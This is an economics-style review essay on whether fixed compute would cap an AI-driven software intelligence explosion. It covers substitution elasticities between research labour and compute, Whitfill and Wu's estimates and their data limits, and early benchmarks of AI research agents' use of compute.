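In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson works through the case where ρ is −0.2 and α is 0.5. Labour is raised to a negative power, so the labour term shrinks toward zero as labour increases. With unlimited labour, only the compute term of 0.5 is left, and the pace is 0.5^(−5), or 32. Progress could therefore be at most about 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers there were and however clever they were.

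The table gives the pace for several values of ρ when compute stays fixed and α is 0.5.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 270 | 25,000 | No ceiling |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 320 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

The ceiling applies to the speed of progress at today's level of difficulty. If ideas get harder to find, progress slows again after reaching the ceiling.

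Forethought concentrates on ρ, but the ceiling also depends heavily on α. If a company divides its budget efficiently, α equals the share of research spending that goes to compute, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. With α at two thirds and ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6.

Even without a ceiling, fixed compute could prevent acceleration. When ρ is 0 and compute gets two thirds of the weight, doubling labour has only a third of the effect of doubling both inputs. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r, the returns to research, by three, which lowers their estimate for language models from 1.9 to about 0.6. Forethought's later calculation reduces r by only a quarter for the same reason, which would lower the 1.9 to 1.4. Whether progress would accelerate depends on which adjustment is right.

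### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

The method relies on a large fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages, which gave companies a reason to use more compute per employee. If compute can easily replace labour, compute per employee should rise a lot. Otherwise, it should rise less, and wages should take up a growing share of the budget.

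Whitfill and Wu measured this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ was 2.58, so labour and compute appeared to be strong substitutes. But this estimate assumes that a given amount of research compute is equally useful however large the leading models become. They therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper.

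In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more near-frontier experiments.

| Data used | σ for research compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
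| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in all their checks, but the 0.89 falls on the other side of 1. The bottleneck it implies would be loose, since with equal weights the ceiling is about 325 times today's pace.

If σ is above 1, AI researchers could accelerate progress on fixed hardware as long as r is above 1. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits the total research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if past ideas helped so much that even a fixed team of human researchers could keep accelerating it, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

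One argument for the second version is that accounting for the size of training runs completely changes the estimate, which should not happen if research compute is the right input.

However, the data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI that year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent.

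Using the wrong constant ratio would not bias σ, but a ratio that changed over time could. Assuming a constant ratio especially weakens the second version, because the number of near-frontier experiments then never changes in the data. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (98 percent of the variation) is poor evidence that the equation is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

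### Ways around a shortage of compute

Some forecasters have borrowed estimates of ρ from other industries. A study of US manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times its present pace. Forethought reports that estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present pace.

Forethought gives good reasons not to rely on these figures. The figures come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because companies learn to organise production differently. The figures also measure the effect of having more workers, not the effect of having better ones. In a survey Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed what would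 happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.

Better researchers could get more out of the same compute by choosing better experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews with AI researchers about what would happen if research labour became abundant. They expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck, but thought AI could design experiments and prioritise projects better. Overall, they suggested progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast.

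AI is already getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.

Researchers can also save compute by testing ideas on small models, but these tests can overstate or understate how well an idea works on large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other methods look less useful at small scale. Josephson notes that researchers first tested multi-query attention mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits weren't obvious. They became clear only as models grew.

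If researchers learned to predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that a one-time gain like this doesn't change whether progress can keep accelerating. To change that, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests.

Another objection is that compute is not really a fixed input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given capability, so researchers can run twice as many experiments. If the efficiency gain also doubles the number of AI researchers, both inputs to research double and neither becomes a bottleneck, even if they are strong complements.

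Chan and colleagues explain why better algorithms may not allow more experiments near the frontier. If useful experiments have to be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training run, better algorithms improve both equally, so a company that uses its efficiency gains to build more capable models can't run any more of these experiments than before. It could instead keep its models' capability fixed and train them with less compute, leaving room for more full-scale tests. This would delay more capable models, but a larger number of cheap AI researchers might speed up later work.

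Forethought replies that near-frontier experiments can't have been essential to algorithmic progress, because the world's capacity to run them has fallen over the past decade and progress hasn't slowed. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite support the claim that capacity has fallen. If training runs grow four- to fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold, the number of possible near-frontier experiments falls by a sixth to a third each year. The claim that progress hasn't slowed is less certain, since measured progress includes better data and the growing value of older methods at larger scale. A shortage of experiments could have slowed the discovery of new methods without a visible slowdown in measured progress.

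Forethought concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds the lower ceilings implausible. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's February essay expects strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15 percent chance of software progress that fast, which is within Forethought's range.

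### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that experiments would be more useful than further analysis of old data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group made. They also suggested testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data.

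Gundlach and colleagues' work on Transformers and LSTMs addresses the second proposal, though only with small models. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised trial as something for companies to do, and noted it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI systems instead of people as the researchers. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

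The survey would be a poor way to find out whether a ceiling exists. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 1.41 if ρ is 0 and by 1.38 if ρ is −0.4. No manager could tell these apart, even though the pace has no ceiling in the first case and can't exceed 5.7 times its current level in the second. Having 1,000 times as many researchers would multiply the pace by 32 if ρ is 0 and by 4.9 if ρ is −0.4. Nobody could increase a human team that much, so experiments with AI researchers are valuable for more than their low cost.

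Early studies of AI agents suggest that poor judgement can waste available compute. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve the training of language models and can normally run three full tests on a model with 345 million parameters. When five agents could instead divide the compute for two of those tests among smaller experiments as they saw fit, they often did worse.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar failure in two case studies. The agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, ran experiments that were too small to give reliable answers, and rejected ideas too early. One agent finished with 59 percent of its budget for model use unspent, even though AI reviewers rated its paper a "Weak Reject".

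METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) found that extra spending on the NanoGPT speedrun helped people more than AI agents. METR estimated that people become better value than agents once the total budget for labour, model use and experiments reaches somewhere between $0 and $3,000. The agents date from the first half of 2026 or slightly later, and newer models may use large budgets better.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that coding agents tended to score higher when they used more of their compute budget. Across 312 runs, the correlation was 0.55 when runs were compared only with others that used the same agent and model. This doesn't establish that extra compute caused the higher scores, because an agent whose search is going well may keep searching for longer.

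*PrimeScientist* (2026) tested the value of choosing research directions carefully. On code-optimisation tasks, its system made fewer attempts than a rival system and got better results. The comparison did not hold processor time equal, so PrimeScientist's system may not have used less compute.

Two newer test environments could separate these effects. *RSIGym* (2026) lets experimenters vary an AI researcher's total budget while keeping everything else fixed, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's first proposal. *TasteVal* (2026) isolates the choice of experiments by having one AI system decide what to test with 40 hours on a single H100 chip, while another writes and runs the code.

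### When ideas also take compute

Until recently, people came up with nearly all the ideas, so compute mainly limited testing. AI systems that do research also need compute to come up with ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Chips running AI systems that do research can't run experiments at the same time, so compute now limits both generating ideas and testing them.

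In language-model training, testing ideas is likely to remain a tighter limit than generating them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a day of research takes an AI model about 500,000 tokens. If models reached expert level without needing more computing power to run than today's, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands, so they could increase the supply of ideas at least 1,000-fold without a similar increase in experiments. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, 1,000 times the labour would make progress only about ten times as fast.

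The balance is different when tests need little compute. A formal proof is easy for a computer to check, so compute limits the discovery of proofs much more than their verification. The same is true of changes to training software that leave the results identical, such as some of the innovations in Barnett's sample. It is least true of methods whose benefits show up only in large models. For those, having more ideas to recombine does little to speed up progress unless researchers can also run more tests or learn more from each one.
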